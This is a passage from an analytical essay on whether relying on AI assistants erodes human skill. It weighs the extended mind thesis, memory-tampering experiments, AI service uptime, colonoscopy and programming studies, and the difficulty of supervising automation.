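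This does explain why people do worse when a tool disappears, but withdrawal tests show them doing worse than people who never used it. In the earlier example, a person's work was worth 130 with AI and, once their skill had faded, 80 without it, while the work of someone who had never used AI was worth 100. The missing assistant explains 30 of the 50 points this person loses, because that is how much it added for a person with full skill. The other 20 are the gap between this person and the one who never used AI. Neither has an assistant during the test, so its absence can't explain that gap, and something must be different about the people themselves.

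Many of the adults in the fractions experiments by Liu and colleagues presumably used ChatGPT in daily life, and it may have become part of how some of them think. But random assignment spread such people across both groups, and both groups did the final problems without AI. If the test removed part of their minds, it did so in the control group too. GPT-5 also probably didn't become part of anyone's mind during the experiment, when it was available in a side panel for twelve problems. Clark and Chalmers say that if Otto had consulted a guidebook once, they would be much less likely to credit him with a lasting belief.

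A better answer applies to people who have used an assistant for years. Clark and Chalmers point out that brains develop to fit the tools people learn with. The 20 missing points might then reflect specialisation, in which the person gives up an ability that duplicated the assistant's and perhaps becomes better at whatever the assistant does badly. That could well happen, but it is a prediction about long-term assisted performance, which the withdrawal tests did not measure.

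### Otto's score without the notebook

The reply is most persuasive for people who use an aid because of a disability. Suppose Otto finds his way on 95 of 100 errands with his notebook and on 20 without it. Another man with an equally poor memory has never kept a notebook and manages 30 by rehearsing every address. A withdrawal test would show Otto 10 errands behind and so seem to count the notebook as a harm. Yet if he has it with him 98% of the time, he completes more than 93 of every 100 errands, about three times as many as the other man. Similarly, a blind person who listens to documents through a screen reader may have become slower at braille. Judging either of them by unaided performance treats the aid that lets them travel or work as an injury.

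Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, discusses a real case from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Some elderly people can look after themselves at home but not in an institution, because familiar objects at home remind them what to do. Dennett claimed that moving them out means "literally separating them from large parts of their minds". Testing them on an unfamiliar ward would badly underestimate how well they cope at home.

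These cases show that unaided performance is the wrong measure of whether an aid is good for someone, but they don't depend on the extended mind. Hardly anyone thinks that glasses are part of the wearer's mind, and nobody judges them by how well the wearer sees without them. Glasses are obviously worth having because the benefit people actually get from them is so large, and the same is true of shopping lists. In the New Scientist article *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, Frankel (2025) quotes the psychologist Lauren Richmond, who points out that a shopper who writes a list and leaves it at home is worse off than one who had planned to remember the items. Few people would give up lists for that reason, and Richmond thinks that offloading may help people in cognitive decline.

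The disability cases are also a poor guide to skills that people lose because of the aid. Otto lost his memory to Alzheimer's disease, and giving up the notebook would not bring it back. A ten-year-old who has a chatbot do her fractions could have learned to do them herself. Physiotherapists routinely make this distinction. They help someone who can never walk again get the best wheelchair available, but they want a patient recovering from a hip operation out of the wheelchair as soon as possible, even though both patients move faster in it. A person with mild memory problems may have lost some abilities for good but have others that practice would preserve.

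### Part of the mind, or something it relies on

Many philosophers reject the extended mind altogether. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse its defenders of confusing coupling with constitution, because a thing can interact constantly with a process without being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat responds to the temperature of the room, but only the strip bends. Otto's notebook may likewise influence his thinking without being part of it. Adams and Aizawa also hold that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas thoughts have a meaning of their own.

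Clark replies that a notebook doesn't have to think by itself to be part of a system that thinks, since a single brain cell doesn't think by itself either. He uses the parity principle to argue that Otto's notebook is part of such a system, rather than relying on the mere fact that Otto and the notebook interact. This answers the charge of a simple fallacy, but his argument then depends on the judgment that the notebook does the same job as a memory, which a critic can deny.

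Rupert objects that scientists should prefer the view that cognition is embedded, unless the extended view explains something more. On the embedded view, thinking happens inside the person but depends heavily, and often in unexpected ways, on things outside. For example, a man who wants to speak to his friend can just look for movement if the friend is the only other thing in the room that moves, so he need not keep a detailed picture of the room in his head. The embedded view explains how the room makes his task easier without treating the room as part of his mind, and it departs less from what scientists already assume. Rupert adds that needing to know about one thing to understand another does not make the first a part of the second. For example, nobody can fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about Germany's economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part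 of the invasion.

Clark and Chalmers claim that their description is simpler. The alternative is to say that Otto went to 53rd Street because he believed the address was in his notebook and the notebook listed 53rd Street. Every explanation of what Otto does would then need this extra step, which they find as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. But the extra step is useful when Otto has left the notebook on a bus or someone else has written in it. Whether an assistant is available and whether it is right are the main things people want to know about relying on AI, so the embedded description seems more useful for this purpose.

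The practical question depends less on this dispute than one might expect. The elderly people in Dennett's example struggle in an institution whether the reminders at home were parts of their minds or only props. If Rupert is right, a person whose skill has faded has lost an ability and gained a prop, rather than moved the ability into the tool, but the loss could still do little harm.

### How well current assistants fit the conditions

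Even if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, an AI assistant may not be part of its user's. Some people now seem to use one constantly, doing hardly any programming or writing without it, but many others turn to it only when they are stuck. People with a phone and a connection usually have easy access to one. Clark and Chalmers don't require access at every moment, since Otto can't read his notebook in the dark and Inga can't consult her memory when she is asleep. But they concede that there might be a problem if the notebook were often missing when Otto needed it.

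Past endorsement is harder to satisfy, because Otto once accepted everything in his notebook, whereas an assistant mostly produces text that its user has never seen. Some assistants store facts that users have told them, much like Otto's entries, but these are a small part of what the assistant provides. A defender can answer that past endorsement is a condition for beliefs, and that a skill is more like the Tetris case, where the player uses the button without having endorsed anything.

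But a Tetris player who turns a shape with the button still decides where to put it, and an AI can also make that decision. Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, describes the man who sat opposite the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and placed the stones where DeepMind's program AlphaGo recommended. AlphaGo won four of the five games. Nyholm asks whether the man could therefore play Go better than the world champion.

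It is hard to believe that the man who played AlphaGo's recommended moves formed a single thinker with it. Removing AlphaGo would have ruined his play, so he passes that test for belonging to a larger thinking system. However, anyone able to read the recommendations could have made the same moves. Nyholm's account of such a system also requires the parts inside and outside the body to affect each other, and the man's understanding of Go had no effect on AlphaGo's choices. People in the fractions experiments who typed "answer?" and copied the reply were in much the same position. Those who asked for hints were more plausibly thinking with the assistant, but they also did about as well on the final problems as people who had never had it. The extended mind reply therefore seems to fit best in the cases where there is the least lost skill to excuse.

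### An added word in a saved list

The condition of automatic trust is hard to apply to an assistant that makes mistakes, because users shouldn't trust it automatically. Clark and Chalmers raised a version of this problem in 1998. They asked whether Otto believes something that another person has secretly put in his notebook, and left the question open. Risko, Kelly and colleagues tested how people behave in such a case in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (2019).

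In the first experiment, 72 students at the University of Waterloo heard lists of about twenty words, one word every four seconds, and typed them into a computer file. The screen then went dark for half a minute while they counted backwards by sevens. When they got the file back, they wrote down the words they had heard and rated their confidence in each. Nobody tampered with the file in the first three rounds, but in the fourth a researcher added an unrelated word to it while the student was counting.

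All 72 students wrote down the added word. This overstates their trust, since there was no penalty for an extra word and 19 of them rated their confidence in it at 0%. But at the end, the researchers told them that the last list might contain an added word and asked them to find it. Only 53% picked it when it was at the top of the list, and 28% when it was in the middle.

The third experiment avoided the problem of mechanical copying. Another 120 students judged the words one at a time, first with their file available and later, in a surprise test, without it. The table shows how often they said a word had been on the last list.

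| Type of word | Accepted with the file | Accepted later, without the file |
|---|---|---|
| Really on the last list | 98% | 70% |
| Secretly added to the file | 78% | 48% |
| Never presented | not tested | 4% |

The file helped students recognise far more of the real words. But they were also about twenty times as likely to accept a word they had never heard if it had been added to the file as they were to accept a new word without the file. Many still accepted the added word once the file was gone, which Risko and colleagues call a false memory. Some of these students may only have confused where they had come across the word, because they also accepted 35% of the words from the previous list. A few may have half noticed that something was wrong, because students who accepted an added word in the middle of the list took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for a real word in that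 position.

It was reasonable to trust a file that had been right three times, just as it was reasonable to trust the rigged calculator. And people can adjust their trust. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, found that students were less likely to accept an added word if they knew that someone had tampered with an earlier list, or if they had been warned that the file would not be available at the test.

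That warning had an effect even though it gave students no reason to suspect tampering. Pereira and colleagues had reasoned that people who expect to have a file make less effort to remember its contents, and so have little to compare it with later. If that explains the result, an internal memory of the same contents protected people from an error in their external memory. The extended mind reply treats such a duplicate as dispensable.

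Defenders could relax the trust condition, since people don't trust their own memories blindly either. Inga may wonder whether the museum is on 53rd Street or 54th and look it up. Trusting a resource by default, with occasional doubts, might be enough to make it part of one's mind. This is a sensible change, but how much a user should trust a language model by default depends on the kind of question, and the user has to know enough to tell which kind they are asking.

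### What Clark says about AI

Clark still holds the thesis. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) argues that humans by nature build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people think about the threats and promises of the coming age. In Frankel's article, he treats extending the mind as neither good nor bad in itself. He accepts that offloading can lead to more offloading, and he worries that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks.

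He also advises people to treat generative AI like a colleague who sometimes has great ideas and is sometimes "entirely off the rails". The advice is good, but a user who follows it does not trust the assistant automatically, so the assistant fails a condition that Clark helped to write. He recommends thinking about a subject before consulting AI, because he believes this greatly improves the essay's originality and structure. If he is right, the user's unaided skill affects the quality of the joint work even while the assistant is available. Frankel's example gives only limited support for this claim, because it concerns brain activity rather than the quality of the essays. People who had first written an essay unaided kept high brain connectivity when they wrote a second version with ChatGPT.

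Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, go further than Clark and argue that AI should count as a component of the user's own cognition. They want designers to make AI safe by shaping how person and system regulate each other, but they list deskilling among the risks. They accept that writing and calculation often reorganised mental work without causing decline, but they think generative AI is different because it also explains, weighs evidence and recommends. Users may then lose the ability to check its output while still wrongly believing that they understand it.

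Gutoreva and colleagues add that the danger is "unstructured delegation" and not deskilling in itself. Since they object to such delegation partly because it leads to deskilling, they probably mean that some skills, but not those of judgment, can be lost without much harm. They admit that nobody has directly validated their framework, so it gives no estimate of how quickly those skills fade. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) also starts from extended cognition and discusses creative atrophy and alienation as possible risks, which suggests that people can believe minds extend into machines and still worry about what happens to the human part.

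### Losing part of a larger mind

The extended mind thesis makes it worse for a person to be left without an assistant. If Clark and Chalmers are right and an assistant meets all their conditions for some user, losing it would be like losing part of one's brain, which most people would consider a terrible injury. Clark and Chalmers themselves suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers what the thesis would mean for a person's right to mental integrity. A company that shut down such an assistant would be doing something closer to hurting those users than to ending a subscription.

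The person's own skill is also part of the extended thinker, and it can fade while the assistant works perfectly. Sometimes this will hardly matter, just as most people who lose one kidney live normally on the other, although they no longer have a spare. In other cases the assistant cannot make up for the loss. If an assistant drafts a good contract only when a lawyer asks it the right questions, the two together will draft worse contracts as her knowledge fades, even if she always has access to it.

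Telling these cases apart requires the same quantities as before. A believer in the extended mind can redescribe V_with as the performance of the whole thinker, V_without as the performance of a thinker with a part missing, and p as the share of occasions on which the thinker is whole. These descriptions don't change the numbers, so wherever the boundary of the mind lies, the person whose skill has faded is still just as far ahead of someone who never used AI and just as far behind someone who kept the skill.

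The thesis also can't make being without the assistant less of a loss, because it covers only assistants that are easily available in most relevant situations. If an assistant is that available, the calculator reply already made a good case that the occasions without it matter little. An assistant that is less available is not part of the person's mind by Clark and Chalmers' own test.

The thesis could reduce ω, the separate value of the skill. Some people mind losing a skill because they want to do the thing themselves, and if the assistant is part of them, then doing it with the assistant is doing it themselves. This might comfort a novelist who worked out every chapter in a long exchange with the same assistant. It offers less comfort to someone who pastes in a prompt and sends off the result, or to someone who wanted the skill to avoid depending on anyone else.

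## When the assistant is not there: unaided skill as a fallback

Sooner or later, most people who rely on an AI assistant will have to do some of its work themselves. Danaher, who defends such assistants, accepts that losing the skill to do so can leave them worse off. If thinking matters to people only for its results, he argues, losing the ability to do it hurts them only when they lose contact with their tools or the tools break down. They could protect themselves by staying able to cope alone, but whether that is worth the effort depends on how likely those events are and how severe the effects would be. Danaher thinks total disconnection is relatively rare, so the effort may be wasted.

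His own example is his household budget. His bank's software sorts his spending and suggests ways to save, so he no longer keeps track in his head, and he saves more than he used to. Nobody pays him to budget or relies on his guidance about it. If the software vanished for a month, he would probably overspend a little. The same reasoning is less reassuring for a doctor who loses the tool in the middle of an examination.

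### How bad the bad days would have to be

In the earlier example, a task is worth 130 with AI. Done alone, it is worth 100 to someone who never used AI and 80 to someone whose skill has faded. If the assistant is available a fraction p of the time, the person with the faded skill averages 80 + 50p. They are better off than if they had never used AI whenever p is above 0.4, so the assistant could be missing more than half the time. In general, if AI adds G when it is available and the faded skill subtracts L when it isn't, the break-even availability is L / (G + L).

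This treats every occasion as equally important. Suppose instead that the assistant is missing on one occasion in a hundred, and that this occasion matters k times as much as each of the others. The AI user gains 30 on each of the other 99, or 2,970 in total, and loses 20k on the one. The loss cancels the gain when k is 148.5. If the assistant is missing on one occasion in ten, the loss cancels the gain when k is only 13.5.

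Someone who will use AI anyway only has to decide whether practising without it is worth the time. If the assistant is unavailable 1% of the time and the stakes are ordinary, their faded skill lowers their output by an average of 0.2 per task. That is about 0.15% of their output, equivalent to just under four minutes of a 40-hour week, so practising for longer than that would lose more than it saved. If the times when the assistant is unavailable matter ten times as much as usual, up to about 37 minutes of practice a week would be worthwhile. The need for a fallback is therefore a poor reason to avoid AI altogether, but it can be a good reason to practise a little.

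### How often AI services are down

AI companies publish figures on what percentage of the time their services work. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude assistants, reported 98.82% for claude.ai over the 90 days to 10 June 2026, and was reporting 99.36% by 26 August. Notebookcheck, a technology site, lists OpenAI's own 90-day figures for ChatGPT and for its API, which other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models. The last two columns of the table convert these percentages into hours and the stakes that would cancel the gain in the example.

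| Service | Share of time available | Hours down in 90 days | Stakes that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, to 10 June | 98.82% | 25.5 | 126 times the usual |
| claude.ai, to 26 August | 99.36% | 13.8 | 233 times |
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 | 415 times |
| OpenAI API | 99.94% | 1.3 | about 2,500 times |

These services are less dependable than businesses expect of their software. The Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the availability of Anthropic's API at around 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and calls this below the usual enterprise standard. That is still far above 40%, and a lot of work can wait. Someone who has to put off a report until the afternoon loses a few hours, whether or not they could have written it alone.

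The share of time a service is running is only an upper limit on p, the probability that the assistant is available when needed, because p also depends on the user's circumstances. An employee may not be allowed to paste a client's files into a chatbot. A teacher who plans lessons with AI still has to answer pupils' questions on the spot. For them, the assistant may be unavailable a third of the times they need it, even if the company's servers never fail.

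These percentages also exclude the times when a company withdraws a model or cuts off a customer while its servers are still running. Such interruptions may be rarer than outages, but they last longer, and the work can't wait for the service to come back.

### When absence and high stakes go together

Most outages are probably unrelated to what any one user is doing. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. A lawyer's deadline doesn't make any of these failures more likely. If outages occur at random, the tasks they interrupt have ordinary stakes on average, far below the multiples in the table.

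In other cases, the event that makes the assistant unavailable also makes skilled work more important. A flood that fills a hospital's emergency department with patients can also cut its internet connection, and a cyberattack can disable the assistant just when a company most needs people who can work without it.

A more common example is an exam that forbids AI because the result matters. Suppose a student does 200 exercises with AI during the term and then sits one exam without it. On the figures above, the exam would have to matter as much as 300 exercises to cancel the gain. It easily could, since many courses give exercises little or no weight in the grade. The high-school students in the trial by Bastani and colleagues were in roughly this position. They practised with a chatbot and then did worse in the exam.

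### What happened in four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence of the harm that faded skill might cause comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. As part of a trial, the clinics then used the system on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

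The nineteen doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had AI. Taken at face value, AI brought no gain to offset the loss, so no level of availability would have made it worthwhile. But the difference could be chance, and in a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by 8.1 points. With a gain of 8.1 and a loss of 6.0, the break-even availability is 0.43. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstate the gain, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have come to rely on AI. If so, the break-even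 availability is higher.

It is also unclear how much harm the missed adenomas would do. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, per examination before and after (0.062 and 0.063), and they found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after. These numbers are too small to show that patients were just as safe, but they give no sign that the doctors were missing the most dangerous growths.

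It is uncertain whether AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have tired the doctors or left them less time. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which a rushed schedule would reduce. The rate also fell most at the clinics where it had started highest, which would happen if their early results were partly luck.

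Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. The researchers offer a fairly similar explanation, assuming that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result surprised him, and he attributed it partly to overreliance (Rogelberg, 2025).

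If inattention caused the decline, the decline may pass once the AI is permanently removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed thirteen Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The table shows the results.

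| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas theirs had stopped, and suggest that any deskilling may disappear over time. If so, intermittent access to an assistant would be worse for users than losing it permanently, perhaps because people keep waiting for prompts when the assistant is unavailable.

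The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring, though. AI didn't help the experienced doctors even while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The confidence interval for that group also includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish fall. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence inconsistent. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill only in the Polish study.

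### Practising with the AI off

A fall in unaided detection is not necessarily a reason to give up AI. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise one part of a job less can pay more attention to the rest, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They want hospitals to measure performance both with and without AI, and to schedule periods of work or simulation without it.

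Van de Sande and colleagues mention autopilot as a precedent. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori also compare their result to aviation, where they say excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills, and cite *Flying the needles*, a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann. Pilots are a good example of people who should keep a skill they seldom need. An airliner can't stop in mid-air until its autopilot works again, and a mistake can kill everyone on board, so on the rare occasions when the autopilot fails, the stakes may well be thousands of times the usual.

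Yet the passengers don't learn to fly, because the pilots can do it for them. Many organisations could likewise keep just a few people in practice. If only a seventh of a department's work is too urgent to wait, three people out of twenty can cover it during an outage, and the other seventeen needn't practise. But the three have to be on duty when the assistant fails, and everyone will need them at once. The plan also can't help someone working alone, such as a student in an exam.

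### A second assistant

Having a second assistant ready is an easier precaution than keeping up an unaided skill. If two services are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down for about 53 minutes a year, and few people would keep up a skill to cover that.

But services may not fail independently. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the primary cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. Services from two AI companies that rent computers from the same cloud provider could fail together. If a tenth of each service's downtime had a shared cause, both would be down at the same time for more than nine hours a year. The study covers only Microsoft, so we can't use it to determine the true fraction. A second assistant also doesn't help people whose own connection has failed or whose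 employer forbids AI.

A backup assistant that doesn't depend on the same company helps when that company ends someone's access, and for most office work it is probably a better fallback than practicing the work unaided.

### How quickly a person, or a profession, can relearn

People who lose their assistant can also relearn the skill, but whether they can do so quickly enough depends on how long the assistant is unavailable. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models skill as recovering by a fixed fraction of the remaining gap in each unit of time. In one illustration, skill adapts over about five weeks. At that rate, a person would close 63% of the gap in five weeks but only 3% in a day, so relearning would not help in an outage of a few hours.

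If the assistant is gone for good, the size of the loss depends heavily on relearning. In the running example, the person starts 20 points behind someone who never used AI and slowly catches up. At Lambiotte's illustrative rate, the total loss equals five weeks at the full 20 points, which a little over three weeks of earlier AI use, at a gain of 30 points a task, would offset. If the skill never came back, seven and a half years without AI would cancel five years of gains. These calculations apply to someone who once had the skill, and learning it for the first time will usually take longer.

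People who could relearn a skill may still never do so. Lambiotte mainly studies a whole population, such as a profession, whose members choose between working alone and with AI. The value of work done alone equals the person's skill, from 0 to 1, while work done with AI has a fixed value, b, for everyone. Skill grows with practice and fades with AI use. From time to time, each person looks at a colleague and tends to copy whichever way of working has the higher value.

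If everyone starts as an expert, AI spreads only when b, the value of AI-assisted work, is above 1, the value of expert work. But once everyone relies on AI, a fall in b to just below 1 doesn't make them go back to working alone. The first person to give up AI has almost no skill left and earns very little, so nobody wants to copy them, and they may return to AI before they have recovered. Working alone spreads again only if such people's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is worth more than AI-assisted work. With Lambiotte's standard settings, b has to fall below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, a population made up entirely of experts or entirely of AI users would stay that way, even though experts produce more.

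The threshold for going back to working without AI depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget. When Lambiotte doubled the speed of relearning, the threshold rose from 0.32 to 0.49, so a smaller fall in the value of AI was enough to bring people back. Retraining those who want to work alone should therefore make AI adoption easier to undo. Slower forgetting helps by giving people more time before they become stuck.

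A brief rise in b can be enough to keep a population working with AI after b falls again. In one set of simulations, Lambiotte let a few people switch at random and raised b from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might. When b returned to 0.6 after 15 units of time, the population went back to working alone, but when it returned after 17, the population stayed with AI in every run. If people reconsider how they work about once a week, these periods last about three and a half months and just under four months.

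The model also gives some support to keeping a few experts who work without AI. Populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill could end up in opposite states, depending on who had the skill. In one case, a unit of skill had about three times as much influence on the outcome when it was held by someone who worked without AI as when it was held by an AI user, whose skill was still fading. A profession that wants to be able to return to unaided work may therefore do better with a skilled minority who work without AI than with the same amount of skill spread thinly among people who use AI every day.

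Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so its thresholds and its four-month figure are not forecasts. The people in the model also compare only what they and their colleagues earn now, so they never accept a few bad weeks in return for better years afterwards. Real people do accept this when they retrain for a new job. An employer or a professional body could pay for those weeks, and the population might then return even in cases where it stays stuck in the model.

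## Checking the assistant's work: when assisted performance depends on skill

AI assistants make mistakes, and somebody has to catch them. If catching them uses the same skill as doing the work, losing that skill lowers V_with even when the assistant is always available.

Someone who hands a task to AI practises it less and can gradually lose their feel for what a good answer looks like. They then miss errors they would once have caught, so the work they produce with the assistant gets worse. This is hard for them to notice, because the errors they miss look to them like correct work. Suppose an assistant makes ten mistakes a month and its user catches six. Two years later, it still makes ten, but she catches only three. To her, the assistant seems to make half as many mistakes as before, so she may reasonably decide to check it less.

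The average loss per task from weaker checking is the assistant's error rate, times the fall in the share of errors the user catches, times the damage from each missed error. If the assistant gets one task in twenty wrong, the user's catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, and each missed error does 200 points of damage, the loss is 3 points per task. In the running example, a task is worth 130 points to a skilled person with AI and 100 to the same person alone, so the user would still be 27 points ahead of someone who never used AI. A missed error would have to do 2,000 points of damage, about fifteen times the task's value, to cancel the whole gain. Few newsletter mistakes do that much damage, but a wrong drug dose can, as can an error in a tax formula that a company applies to every invoice.

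Skill also matters before the assistant produces anything, because someone has to frame the task. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) gives two examples. When a model drafts reports from a template, a senior partner gets barely more out of it than a first-year associate. For advising a client on strategy, the model alone provides little, but a veteran consultant who knows what to ask can learn a lot from it. The gain that depends on skill, β, is small for template reports and large for strategy advice, so a consultant whose skill fades loses much more on strategy work.

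### The operator who only watches

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic statement of this argument. It concerns industrial plants where engineers automate the controls and leave a person to monitor them and take over if something goes wrong. Because that person takes over only when there is a fault, they need more skill than the old operators did, yet they get far less practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace it, since people develop such knowledge by using it and seeing what happens.

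Bainbridge argued that an unskilled person can't be relied on to watch the dials and call for help, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, and someone still has to notice if they fail. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to fix. Fluent writing may hide a language model's errors in a similar way, although *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

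Bainbridge also raised a concern about the next generation of operators. Those of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and the automated systems may have been "riding on their skills". Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) similarly argues that today's productivity gains from AI come largely from people who developed their judgment before AI existed. If so, trials with experienced workers overstate how much their successors will gain from the same assistant.

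The comparison with AI assistants is imperfect. A plant operator may have only minutes to work out what is wrong, while someone checking a draft contract can spend the afternoon on it. Reading a document you asked for is also less tedious than watching a dial that never moves. Bainbridge's point about attention therefore applies best to people who approve many outputs in a row that are nearly always correct, while her point about lost knowledge applies more widely.

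### Programmers who hadn't met the errors

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people who work with AI still learn what they need to supervise it. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI on finding errors in code, reading code, and the ideas behind the library.

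The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to the summary by Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study. The actual gap may be slightly smaller, since Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The AI group gained little in exchange. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. However, all of them completed both programs, while four of the 26 others ran out of time.

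The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin explain that both groups had read plenty of code, but people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This fits Bainbridge's claim that people learn how a system behaves by running it themselves. But the breakdown by question type was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't committed to it in advance, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it heavily.

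Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
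| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people who had the assistant do their checking scored lowest and took longest. They may have been struggling more than the others, and four people are too few to tell. But checking is the part of the job that a supervisor of AI most needs to be able to do.

This is a case of failing to form a skill rather than losing one. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and using a chatbot for at most 35 minutes presumably didn't reduce their general ability. The quiz also came right after the task, and it measured unaided performance. It didn't test whether the AI group would let more errors through when supervising an assistant, as the argument about V_with requires.

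### Rusting intuition

The evidence that experts lose their ability to check the assistant's work is weaker. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 staff of a North American hospital system, including fifteen radiation oncologists, through their first year with an AI program that drafts radiation plans for cancer patients. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to control the tumour while sparing healthy organs. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed staff thinking aloud in 52 working sessions.

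Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after some months, a senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He less often sensed immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan. A physicist said the program's suggestions had all begun to look right to him, even when they were not perfect. One of the dosimetrists, who work out the details of each plan, had normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, but with the program she often stopped after one or two.

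These data mostly show what staff believed was happening to them. Ehsan and colleagues did not measure how many errors people missed, and they had no comparison group. They report that no errors occurred when the dosimetrist cut back on alternatives, and that the plans remained acceptable. Their only test without AI was an informal exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan from scratch and took longer than they used to.

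Some staff could still check the program. The researchers had added a display that showed which colleagues had changed its plans and why. One oncologist said that in one month his team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed. So the human check was valuable, though nobody knows whether it was getting worse.

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, offer a theory of why experts might not notice such a decline. A surgeon who stops operating knows she is out of practice. But if she operates every week with an AI assistant, she may assume her skills are still sharp because the operations go well, even though the assistant has been making some of the decisions she used to make. The paper contains no new data, and Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research at the time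 on how AI assistants affect their users' skill.

Macnamara and colleagues cite data from aviation. Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had learned to fly by hand but had spent most of their careers with high levels of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact. Their mental skills had declined much more. Some lost track of where the aircraft was, or failed to recognise and deal with failed instruments. The pilots had supervised automation for years, but this had apparently not maintained the skills that supervision requires. Macnamara and colleagues expect AI assistants to erode skill more than autopilots do because the assistants take over more of the thinking, which is plausible but untested.

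### Experts and novices given wrong advice

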